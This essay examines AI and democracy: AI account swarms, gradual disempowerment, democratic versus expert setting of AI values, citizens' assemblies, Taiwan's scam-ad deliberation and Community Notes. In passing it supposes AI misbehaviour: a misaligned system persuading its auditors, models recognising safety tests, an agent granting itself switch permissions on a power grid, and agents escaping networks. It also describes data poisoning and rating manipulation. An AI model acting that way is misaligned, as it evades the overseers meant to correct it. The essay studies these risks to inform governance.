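People can forge public opinion with a *swarm*, a group of AI-controlled accounts that work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha, Tang and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes accounts with lasting identities and memories. These accounts pursue a common goal but write differently from one another, adapt to people's responses, work on several platforms and need little supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often posted near-identical messages, which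 made them easier to detect.

The older networks weren't very effective. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some limits on such operations, because one person could run thousands of convincing accounts that join many communities and stay for years.

A swarm of fake accounts could persuade people by making an opinion look popular, even with poor arguments. People often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think. If accounts in a gardening group, a parents' forum and a football chat all oppose a new vaccine, readers may mistake this for independent agreement.

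Independence matters because errors cancel out only if people make different ones. Suppose 100 people estimate what a hospital will cost, and each is typically wrong by £10 million. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by only £1 million. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, *n* estimates contain as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at just 0.1, the 100 estimates contain as much information as about nine independent ones, and the typical error of their average rises to £3.3 million. No crowd with that correlation, however large, can do better than ten independent people. A swarm's operator could also choose the direction of the shared error.

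Television and newspapers already spread the same errors to many people, and nobody has measured how much a swarm would add. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and they note that people might respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on professional journalists. But private groups expose people to fewer opposing views, and if everyone distrusts unknown accounts, ordinary people will have a harder time being heard than celebrities.

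There is better evidence that propagandists are already trying to influence AI itself. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles seem to be meant for programs that collect text to train language models. If this works, someone who has never seen the network's articles could still get its claims from a chatbot.

As a defence, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination, so that no one has to judge whether each post is true. This will be hard to do fairly, because real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. Platforms may also be reluctant, since fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose outside audits and financial penalties, but they warn that governments could misuse such rules against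 platforms they dislike.

### How much institutions need people

Even a well-informed and well-organised public needs some way to make leaders listen. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly take this away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers and customers.
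2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more of this work.
3. Institutions that keep relying on people fall behind rivals that don't, so they hand over work even if they would prefer not to.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to give them what they want.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. For example, owners of automated companies can use their wealth to influence the media and the law, which people might otherwise have used to protect themselves.

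No step requires a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Nor does anyone have to want power over the public, as someone would in a coup with obedient AI.

Taxes show how people can lose bargaining power when AI replaces their work. Imagine a state that raises £100 billion a year, £90 billion of it from people's work and spending. If a tenth of them stop working and buying for a year, the state loses about £9 billion, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, and the state raises £10 billion from people and £30 billion from each of three AI companies. The same strike would cost the state about £1 billion, while losing one company would cost it £30 billion. The state would therefore have more reason to negotiate with a company that threatened to leave than with the strikers.

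AI can also make people's consent matter less. A government with obedient machines needs fewer soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, just as an executive with obedient AI needs fewer accomplices.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The third step is probably the most vulnerable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. If AI put a third of a country's workforce out of a job, the unemployed could still elect a government that taxed or restricted automation. Companies would also sell less to people who had lost their wages. These pressures might stop the process long before people became powerless.

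Whether it does depends on how quickly people notice and on what other countries do. A government that restricts automation may lose business to one that doesn't, which is why competition is so important to the argument. The interruption is also more likely after a sudden shock. If firms simply stop hiring and let people retire, a third of the workforce may never be out of work at the same time.

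Another objection is that people can keep power without being useful to the economy. Governments work hard to please pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, because pensioners vote. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one despite a large income that doesn't come from taxing ordinary workers. So the fourth step isn't inevitable, because strong institutions can survive when a government has other sources of income.

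These examples are only partly reassuring. Norway still needed its people as nurses, soldiers and engineers despite its oil wealth, and pensioners have working children and former colleagues who would object if the government took away their votes. If AI did nearly everything, nobody with a legal right would have much else to bargain with, and no country has tested whether the right would survive in those conditions.

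People might also stay powerful by owning AI. If every citizen held shares in the companies that did the work, the minister in the example would have to answer to citizens as shareholders. This is a serious answer, but somebody would have to adopt it as policy, and most people own little of the AI industry now. Kulveit and colleagues also think people could avoid disempowerment through regulation, international coordination and new ways to strengthen human influence. They rightly call for much more research and data, because their case is a forecast about incentives and has far less direct evidence than the case about persuasion.

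### The cost of waiting

Solving technical alignment wouldn't remove most of these effects. Velez's chatbot, for example, argued in secret because researchers told it to. Governments can act on this now, without knowing how to control a superintelligence. They could require companies to disclose what they train models to promote, as Vargiu and Nai suggest, or have auditors send a chatbot the same political questions every week and look for changes.

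Technical safety still helps, because engineers can make models more accurate and train them to refuse some requests. Persuasion also affects people's ability to control AI, because a misaligned system could use it on its auditors, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Auditors are easier to target than voters because their job is to read the system's output.

Whether people could later reverse an effect also matters. The opinions in the persuasion experiments mostly drifted back within a year, and a party that loses an election to a rival with a better chatbot can buy its own before the next. Lost bargaining power would be harder to recover. Workers who can still stop the economy can demand a share in AI companies or stronger legal rights, but if they wait until nobody needs their work, they will have much less leverage. A public that swarms had misled, or whose letters officials no longer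 read, would also find it harder to agree on what to demand.

This is a strong argument about order, at least for rules that protect people's income, votes and influence, but a weaker one about priority. AI's measured effects on elections are small so far, and they don't show that a government should move money from technical safety to policing chatbots. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI can reduce trust in democracy and distract from older threats, such as the intimidation of election officials. A government that wanted to protect its voters this year might do more good by guarding polling stations than by policing chatbots.

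## Should the public or specialists decide what AI may do?

Voters who keep their influence over AI may still use it badly. One argument for letting specialists decide what AI may do is that most people have never tested a model or read a safety case. But an engineer can know how to train a model without knowing whether a chatbot should help a teenager hide a pregnancy from her parents. Even moral philosophers, who study such questions professionally, disagree about them.

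*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to settle the normative problem. In an *epistocratic* approach (rule by those who know), moral experts or their theories determine the rules. In a *democratic* approach, the people the rules affect determine them.

Who decides the rules is a separate question from how engineers get a model to follow them, though people often confuse the two. Training a model on thousands of people's ratings is not necessarily more democratic than giving it a written list of principles, because a panel of philosophers could tell the raters what to look for and the public could draft the list. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, argues that a model "aligned" to people's preferences follows the preferences of whichever people the company paid to rate it.

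### What disagreement leaves open

Nobody can prove that eating meat is seriously wrong, so a company whose shopping assistant refused to buy it couldn't point to a proof to justify the refusal. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, and about whether there is a single right answer. Steingrüber and Baum call the result a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill it politically, by justifying a rule on the grounds that everyone it affects had a say in it, even if nobody can show that the rule is correct.

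Moral disagreement explains only part of the gap, because an AI system also has to consider law and manners. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal. Two people who agree about the morals and the law may still disagree about which should take priority.

Disagreement alone doesn't favour the public, though, because if experts can't prove that their answer is right, voters can't either. Someone who prefers democratic rules must also argue either that the public's decisions turn out better or that experts would be wrong to impose theirs even if the results were equally good.

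### Would the public get better results?

One argument for letting the public decide is that people know their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of African Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. It also describes a common objection to rule by experts, that any test of expertise will probably select people from similar backgrounds who share the same biases. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), critics already make a similar objection about AI, that the usual ways of training models represent a small elite from one culture.

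Steingrüber and Baum warn advocates of democratic control not to compare biased experts with ideal voters, since voters also seem to act against their own interests sometimes. They add that the argument for democratic control can be made in general or for a single case, and the single-case version is easier to defend. People who claim benefits probably know better than any specialist how a benefits chatbot goes wrong, for instance by demanding a document that people without a fixed address can't get. They are probably no better than specialists at judging which questions about viruses the chatbot should refuse to answer.

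The other argument for better results is mathematical. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what people now call his *jury theorem*, which concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of picking the correct option, that probability is above 50%, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In a large enough group, it is almost certain to be right.

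With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses:

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
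|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | about 75% | about 25% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group can make up for its members' lack of skill. Nine specialists who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct answer by majority vote about 90% of the time, while 101 ordinary voters who are each right 60% of the time do so about 98% of the time. But as Steingrüber and Baum point out, the theorem applies to experts too. A panel of 101 such specialists would almost never be wrong.

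The assumption that voters are right more often than not is doubtful for many questions about AI. Suppose a model has passed every safety test, and a jury must decide whether it is safe to release. Someone new to the subject would probably say yes. Someone who knows that models can recognise tests would want to know whether this one had recognised its tests. When most jurors are inclined towards the wrong answer, a larger jury may be more likely to choose it.

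Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes remain correlated when voters rely on the same evidence or share the same assumptions. Suppose that news coverage is misleading in one case out of five, and each voter is right only 40% of the time in those cases and 65% of the time in the rest. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 voters is right only about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if their votes were independent. A million voters would do no better, because most of them would be wrong whenever the coverage was misleading. The majority is still much more reliable than a single voter. A swarm of fake accounts could mislead voters in the same way as the news coverage.

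Discussion makes people's judgements more alike, because they end up using the same sources, but it also gives each person more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion should improve individual judgement in most cases, though a group can also follow a bad leader or spread a misleading claim. The likely improvement is a reason to prefer a citizens' assembly to an opinion poll on a subject that most people haven't had time to study.

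The theorem also assumes that one of the options is correct. Steingrüber and Baum see a difficulty here for democrats, who start by doubting whether moral questions have correct answers and would then have to assume that they do. A weaker assumption could be enough, namely that a society's shared standards settled the answer before anyone voted. But those standards may not settle a new question, such as whether an AI may pose as a widow's dead husband to comfort her.

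So the theorem fits factual questions best, and specialists usually know more about those. It fits less well on questions of value, where the public has its strongest claim to decide. This makes it a weak argument for public rule over AI, but a decent one for asking many independent specialists instead of relying on one company's safety team.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Even a specialist who would decide better may have no right to decide. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), the philosopher David Estlund asks the specialist, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Estlund suggests that expertise justifies political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise.

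The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was answering, replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are protecting consumers from the majority. He adds that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do so when you don't. In a further reply in Cato Unbound (2006), he calls Estlund's test close to a circular defence of democracy. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further, arguing, according to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote.

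Caplan is right that majority rule ("there are more of us") needs defending as much as expert rule ("I know best"). His tariff example is an easy case for expert rule, however, because the experts only block a rule. Specialists who vetoed a public ban on a harmless AI tool would also only be blocking a rule, but specialists who decide what everyone's assistant will refuse to do are imposing one.

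Obeying experts also poses a practical problem. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's instructions are useful only if a person can follow them more reliably than she can judge the matter herself. In a society with many different views, people often have no reason to obey experts in general, or have reason to obey different ones. Someone who wanted to defer to the best expert on AI risk would first have to identify that expert, and staff at the leading AI companies disagree with one another.

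Steingrüber and Baum think authority is usually the wrong complaint to make about AI. A person with authority, such as a teacher, can give others a reason to act by telling them to, while a person with coercive power, such as a police officer, can restrict what others do. Most AI systems that annoy people restrict them. For example, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed limits how fast its passenger can travel without ordering them to slow down.

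### Does a stubborn assistant coerce anyone?

To show that democratic rules are better because they prevent illegitimate coercion, Steingrüber and Baum say that someone would have to establish four things:

1. The rules of an AI system can coerce the people who use it.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision could justify it.
4. Rule by experts could neither prevent the coercion nor justify it.

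Their main example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If it coerces anyone, the coercer is the person or company that set its rules. Coercion can work through a tool like this, as when an abusive partner limits what someone can do with her bank account. Whether it does so here depends on the customer's alternatives. A customer who can use another assistant or walk to the butcher is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, but she would be coerced if every shop took orders only through that assistant.

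The argument that AI coerces people is therefore weak for most chatbots today, since a dissatisfied user can try another. It is much stronger for a system that decides welfare claims, because a claimant who thinks its rules are unfair can't take her claim to another government.

The next claim is that the coercion would be unjustified. Advocates of democratic control argue that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, and that moral uncertainty prevents a company from justifying its rules. But that uncertainty also raises the question of how we know coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we may be surer of some moral claims than of others. That seems a good answer, since people who strongly disagree about eating meat mostly agree that a stranger shouldn't control what they buy.

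A company might still be able to justify its rule without a vote or a proof. The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a method for acting under moral uncertainty called *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. The decision-maker gives each moral view a weight, scores how good or bad each action would be if that view were right, and picks the action with the highest weighted total.

Suppose that letting the assistant buy meat scores 0 if eating meat is fine and −10 if it is seriously wrong, while refusing scores −2 either way because it restricts the customer. If the company gives a 10% weight to the view that eating meat is wrong, buying scores −1 and the assistant should buy it. At 30%, buying scores −3 and the assistant should refuse. This method is a sensible guide for one person deciding for herself, but it is less convincing as a justification to other people, because a vegan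 and a cattle farmer won't agree on the weight or on whether −10 is the right score.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two problems with deciding by vote instead. Any vote needs rules, such as one person, one vote, and those rules rest on moral assumptions that somebody could reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on something minimal, such as that assistants shouldn't help with murder. That wouldn't settle disputes about meat, and anyone who adds rules to fill the gap is imposing values again.

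The worry about minimal agreement applies only if a democratic decision needs everyone's consent. Majorities can agree on plenty of rules, but justifying those rules to the people who lost is harder. One answer is that a person who ignores a fair vote claims more say than her fellow citizens. She had an equal say this time and may win the next vote. This answer works fairly well for somebody who loses now and then, but poorly for a *persistent minority*, a group that loses every time, as indigenous peoples have in some countries.

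The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Experts could prevent coercion without consulting anyone if people could always choose between several AI systems with different rules. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies, and expect that combining expert judgement with public input will often work better than either alone. But customers acting individually can't stop a popular assistant from becoming the only way to shop, so even the market solution needs some governance.

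### When the majority wants the wrong thing

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley worries about what happens if the public gets its way. He distinguishes two ideas of democracy. *Pluralist* democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, without letting any group force its way of life on the rest. *Homogenizing* democracy arranges society around a set of values, on the assumption that they are true and good and that the majority holds them, at least secretly.

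Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything built there, and most voters think the mosque would teach a false religion, it probably won't get built. A rule that sounds like local democracy would then let one group impose its religion on another.

Masley expects something similar would happen if people voted on AI models' values. A chatbot with the views of the median American would be unsure about evolution and much more conservative than most people who call for democratic AI would like. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, and Masley is glad that the main models don't share the positive view.

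He also quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about Google's attempt to set up a nine-member outside ethics board, which took two years to arrange. One member was a conservative who had made remarks about gay and transgender people that many people found offensive, and the board fell apart within about a week of the announcement. People who call for broader representation in decisions about AI may object to some of the people chosen.

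There might not be a majority view to follow. Suppose a chatbot can refuse a sensitive medical question, answer it with a warning, or answer it plainly. One third of the public prefers these options in that order. Another third prefers a warning, then a plain answer, then a refusal. The rest prefer a plain answer, then a refusal, then a warning. Two thirds then prefer refusing to warning, two thirds prefer warning to answering plainly, and two thirds prefer answering plainly to refusing. Whichever policy the company picks, two thirds of the public would prefer one of the others to it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) cites a more general result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed how hard it is to combine people's rankings while meeting several reasonable democratic conditions.

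Masley objects specifically to voting on the opinions of a private product. He still thinks people have a right to democratic control over AI's dangers and over the concentration of power, much as they should have a say in whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons.

Masley also admits that he shares many of the values today's models express. A conservative who doesn't share them could make Masley's complaint about the companies' staff, who choose one set of values for hundreds of millions of users without even holding a vote. His preferred remedy is for communities with very different beliefs to have their own powerful models. That would help if they could get models as good as everyone else's.

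The usual reply to fears about majorities is that democracies can limit what a majority may do. A constitution that protects freedom of religion would take the decision about the mosque away from the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes limits that come from democracy itself from limits with another source. A majority that abolished free speech or a minority's right to vote would undermine the equality that gives its decisions authority. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people can't govern themselves together unless each is a full member of the community, with a right to equal treatment and moral independence. Other rights, such as the right to control one's own body, may limit majorities even if they have nothing to do with voting.

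Applied to AI, this view would let voters decide how much risk a company may take with a new model, but it would not let them order every chatbot to stop explaining Islam. *Justice After Identity* similarly treats people's preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, but not as the final standard. *Position* also separates whether a process is legitimate from whether it produces good rules, because majorities have often supported discrimination.

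The reply that rights can limit majorities is good, but it gives specialists a role again, because judges would usually have to decide what a right to moral independence means for a chatbot. Rights also won't prevent every annoying rule. A majority could require all assistants to warn users repeatedly about salt without violating anyone's basic liberties. Constitutional democracies therefore already split power between voters and experts, and AI governance needs a sensible split too.

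### Splitting the work

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens should choose society's aims and leave the means to experts. People think about their values and interests all the time, while writing a workable law takes training. Citizens would still need to know whether the experts were pursuing those aims. They could rely partly on parties, unions and the press for that, as they do now.

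*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* divides the work more finely:

| Task | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | Citizens' assembly | It is a question about what a society wants, and there is time to think |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Specialists | It needs speed and training, and the details may be dangerous to share |
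| Responding to an emergency | Officials, within limits an assembly helped to set earlier | Someone must act quickly, but not however they like |
| Reviewing what institutions did | Citizens' assembly | It is a question about whether they kept to accepted norms |

Suppose, for example, that an AI agent schedules repairs on a region's electricity network. At two in the morning, an engineer notices that the agent has given itself permission to operate the switches. Shutting the agent down safely would cut power to 40,000 homes for about six hours.

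A year earlier, an assembly of 120 citizens had spent several weekends on this kind of problem. They heard from engineers, doctors and people who use ventilators at home. They decided that officials may black out homes for up to twelve hours, but never hospitals, if there is more than a 1% chance of losing control of the network. The government wrote this limit into law. (That step is essential. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises as "too anodyne" an OpenAI scheme for public input that wasn't meant to bind anyone.)

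Nobody consults the 120 citizens that night. Three specialists read the logs and estimate the chance of losing control at about 3%. The official on duty is therefore allowed to shut the agent down. She first sends generators to the people on ventilators, then shuts it down.

A second assembly meets a few months later. By then engineers have found that a contractor's mistake caused the problem and that the agent never tried to use the switches. The assembly concludes that the official acted legitimately because she stayed within her limits, given the evidence she had at the time. It judges the network company much more harshly, because the company had known of the same fault for five weeks and told nobody.

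Real incidents would be less clear-cut. If the three specialists had estimated the chance at 0.2%, 0.8% and 6%, the average would be about 2.3%, above the limit, but the middle estimate would be below it. Whether the official could act would depend on how she combined the estimates, and the first assembly hadn't considered that. Choosing between the average and the middle estimate is partly a decision about how cautious to be, even though it looks like a statistical question. An assembly can settle some of these questions beforehand, but not all.

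The review has a weakness too. The full details of how the agent got its permission might help an attacker, so the second assembly may see only a summary. If the network company writes the summary, it could easily leave out the five weeks of silence. The assembly should at least be able to choose its own specialist to read everything and report back.

Assemblies also take time to organise. Landemore fears there may not be enough time for in-person deliberation around the world, so she wants her global consultation to run mostly online. But people who answer questions online may learn less from each other, and that learning was the main reason to expect better judgments from an assembly than from a poll.

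### Is "safe enough" a technical question?

One simple division would leave safety to specialists and everything else to the public. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) suggest something close to this in *Positive Alignment*. They distinguish work that stops AI from causing harm from work that helps people to live well, and argue that some central direction is workable for the first but not for the second. What makes a life good depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs, so they expect any central definition of it to end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

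One proposal would let communities add their own values to a common model. For example, a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. People who disliked their group's version could copy it, change it and leave the group.

The claim about the good life is convincing. A ministry that wrote one definition of a good childhood into every tutoring program would get it wrong for many children. The claim that safety is so different is harder to accept. Laukkonen and colleagues say that people can justify avoiding harm whatever values are at stake, but their list of harms includes bias, misinformation and manipulation. People who agree that manipulation is bad may still disagree about whether a chatbot that keeps urging a smoker to quit is manipulating him.

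Value judgments are also needed when everybody agrees on what the harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as reducing risks to an acceptable level, using criteria that somebody sets at the planning stage. Specialists can estimate a risk, but the estimate alone doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose specialists agree that each large training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous escape. If companies carry out 200 such runs, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. A cancer patient who hopes the next model will find a cure may consider that safe enough, while a healthy person who expects to lose her job to the same model may disagree, even if both accept the estimate.

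Companies now mostly decide for themselves what AI may do, and not very clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that names no limit still sets one in practice through the safeguards it chooses to pay for, but outsiders can't easily see that limit or notice when it changes. Several companies also measured their risks against their competitors', so they could all become less careful.

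Some safety questions are still factual, such as whether an agent can get out of a sealed network, and a vote won't change the answer. An assembly that had set a limit on the total risk also wouldn't need to approve each test.

Central limits on risk still make sense, but for a different reason than the one Laukkonen and colleagues give. A family that dislikes one tutoring program may be able to switch to another, but it can't opt out of the harm when an escaped agent shuts down the local hospital's computers, even if nobody in the family has ever used AI. Somebody will set a level of risk for everyone, whether or not the public takes part. So the argument from coercion, which was rather weak against an assistant that won't buy meat, is much stronger here. The public has a better claim to decide how much danger a company may create than to decide what its chatbot says about Jefferson Davis.

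## What have tools for public participation in AI achieved?

Since 2022, governments and AI companies have repeatedly asked ordinary people for their views on AI, and supporters often cite the results as proof that democratic control works. That claim is easier to judge if we know who took part, what changed afterwards, and who measured the change (often the organisers themselves).

### Taiwan's scam advertisements

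The best-known success story comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang recalls that Facebook was showing people in Taiwan a video of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, offering investment advice in Mandarin. The video was one of many *deepfakes*, realistic imitations made with AI. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what people should do together, and 447 citizens deliberated in groups of ten. Within months, new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and Tang writes that the scam ads were gone by 2025.

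Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that text messages drew 1,760 valid replies and that 447 people attended an online event on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. A Taiwanese university ran the event with Stanford University, and participants answered the same survey before and after it.

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four questions, none specifically about scam advertisements. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and the other three were about how platforms should use AI against false information. The organisers' materials did mention forged celebrity videos, and a transcript on SayIt describes the group as having discussed liability for investment scams.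 But the ministry's published results include no question on advertisers' identity or on who should pay when a scam succeeds.

Most participants wanted tough rules. After the discussion, 85.5% supported large fines for platforms that harm information integrity through AI, and 83.5% wanted the government to suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed. Support for both measures had been slightly higher before the discussion. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell much further, by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%. This drop counts in the event's favour because it suggests that people reconsidered a popular idea after hearing arguments against it. Participants' scores on a short quiz also rose by about half a question.

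Tang describes the group as mirroring the population by age, education, region and occupation. The organisers matched it on age, gender and region, but about 88% of participants had a college degree or more, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work. The organisers texted phone numbers chosen at random, but fewer than one text in a hundred produced a usable reply, and random selection doesn't make a group representative if the people who reply are unusual.

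It is also hard to tell how much the event influenced the law. Parliament passed the Fraud Prevention Act on 12 July 2024 (Tseng and Yang, *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*), and it took effect on 31 July (Baker McKenzie, *Taiwan*). This sequence fits Tang's story, but Taiwan had already ordered platforms to verify the advertisers of financial products in 2023, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). The ministry says only that the participants' views were in line with the cabinet's draft. Liu's (2024) case record, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the event's impact, but no change in the law. The deliberation may have helped a stronger law pass quickly, but the policy was already under way when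 the first texts were sent.

Facebook's owner, Meta, gave in because of the fines it faced, according to the Reuters investigation, which was based on internal company documents. Regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Its staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to verify its advertisers.

### Did the advertisements disappear?

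Scam advertisements in Taiwan became much rarer, if the ministry's figures are right. It told Reuters that the rate of investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96% and that of advertisements impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers had a smaller effect, immediately reducing scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by at most 29%. Both sets of figures could be right, because Taiwan also scanned for scams with its own AI and let citizens report them. But given Meta's figure, verification probably didn't cause the whole fall.

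On neither measure did the advertisements disappear. Meta took down more than 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, as 蘇 (2026) reports in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*. That is about 16,000 a day. The total since March 2024 is 10.9 million, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. These counts need some care, since a company that catches more advertisements before anybody sees them will also report more removals. But some still reached people. From May 2025, Taipei's city government was sending Meta removal notices every day or two, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported. In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million for breaking the rules on disclosing AI-generated images of people in advertisements, and another NT$5 million over its handling of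 scam advertisements, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. (Meta replied that it had dealt with over 99% of reported links within the 24-hour limit.)

People in Taiwan also continued to encounter investment scams elsewhere. *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026) reports that 75% of 2,755 people polled in October 2025 had received suspicious investment messages. That figure covers every channel and gives no trend, so it is weak evidence about Facebook.

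However, Meta's documents show that when Taiwan blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the same ads more often to people in other countries, and staff wrote that the harm moved with the ads. The 447 participants could not have known this, and the people abroad who received the scams took no part in the deliberation. A national deliberation about a cross-border problem can therefore help the nation while doing little to reduce the problem worldwide.

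So Tang's claim is wrong as stated, but the more modest version is still impressive. A small democracy forced one of the world's largest companies to change how it sells advertising, after a sample of citizens had backed strict rules for platforms. The fine probably did more to change the company's behavior than the deliberation did.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Tang says the Taiwanese groups were looking for "uncommon ground", meaning ideas that people with different views can all find reasonable. Software can also search for such ideas through *bridging*, which ranks statements by how much support they get across groups that usually disagree. A statement that one large group loves and another hates ranks low, even if it has more supporters in total.

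The largest working example is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it well. It does this by finding the numbers that best fit the following formula across all the ratings:

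*rating ≈ μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)*

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and the user intercept measures how generous a rater is. The two factors place raters and notes on a scale that the model infers from who tends to agree with whom. The model gets no data on anyone's politics, though in the United States the scale has mostly matched the left-right divide. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. A note generally needs an intercept of about 0.4 for X to publish it.

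Suppose 80 raters have a factor of −1 (the left) and 20 have a factor of +1 (the right). Everyone is equally generous, so all the user intercepts are 0, and μ is 0.2. The left thinks note A is perfect and the right thinks it is useless. Both sides think note B is fairly good.

| | Average rating from the left (80 people) | Average rating from the right (20 people) | Average of all ratings | Note factor | Note intercept |
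|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings. For note B it gives 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7 for everybody. Note A would win a simple average, but its intercept is only 0.3, so X publishes note B. The left can't change this by bringing in more people who think the same way. (The real system also penalises large numbers, especially large intercepts, so it needs more evidence than this before it believes that a note has broad appeal.)

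Bridging measures agreement, not truth, so a note repeating a flattering falsehood about a country could pass if both sides believe it. A correct note may also never appear because one side refuses to accept a well-established fact. The system therefore tends to be least useful on the most divisive subjects, even though people might especially want it there.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million Community Notes on X from 2021 to early 2025 and found that more than 90% were never published. Those that were published often appeared late. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that a note cut later reposts of a post by almost half, but reduced total reposts by far less because most people had shared the post before the note appeared.

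Raters can also cheat. Suppose 20 supporters of note A spend a month rating other notes the way the right does, so that the model gives them a factor of +1. Then they all rate note A as helpful. The right's average rating for it rises from 0 to 0.5, the note's intercept rises to 0.55, and X publishes it, even though honest ratings from hundreds of supporters hadn't been enough. A swarm of AI accounts could do the same with less effort.

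A single scale may also miss people who don't belong to either of the main sides. In a country divided by both religion and language, the model may capture only the religious divide and count agreement across it as general agreement, even if speakers of the minority language object.

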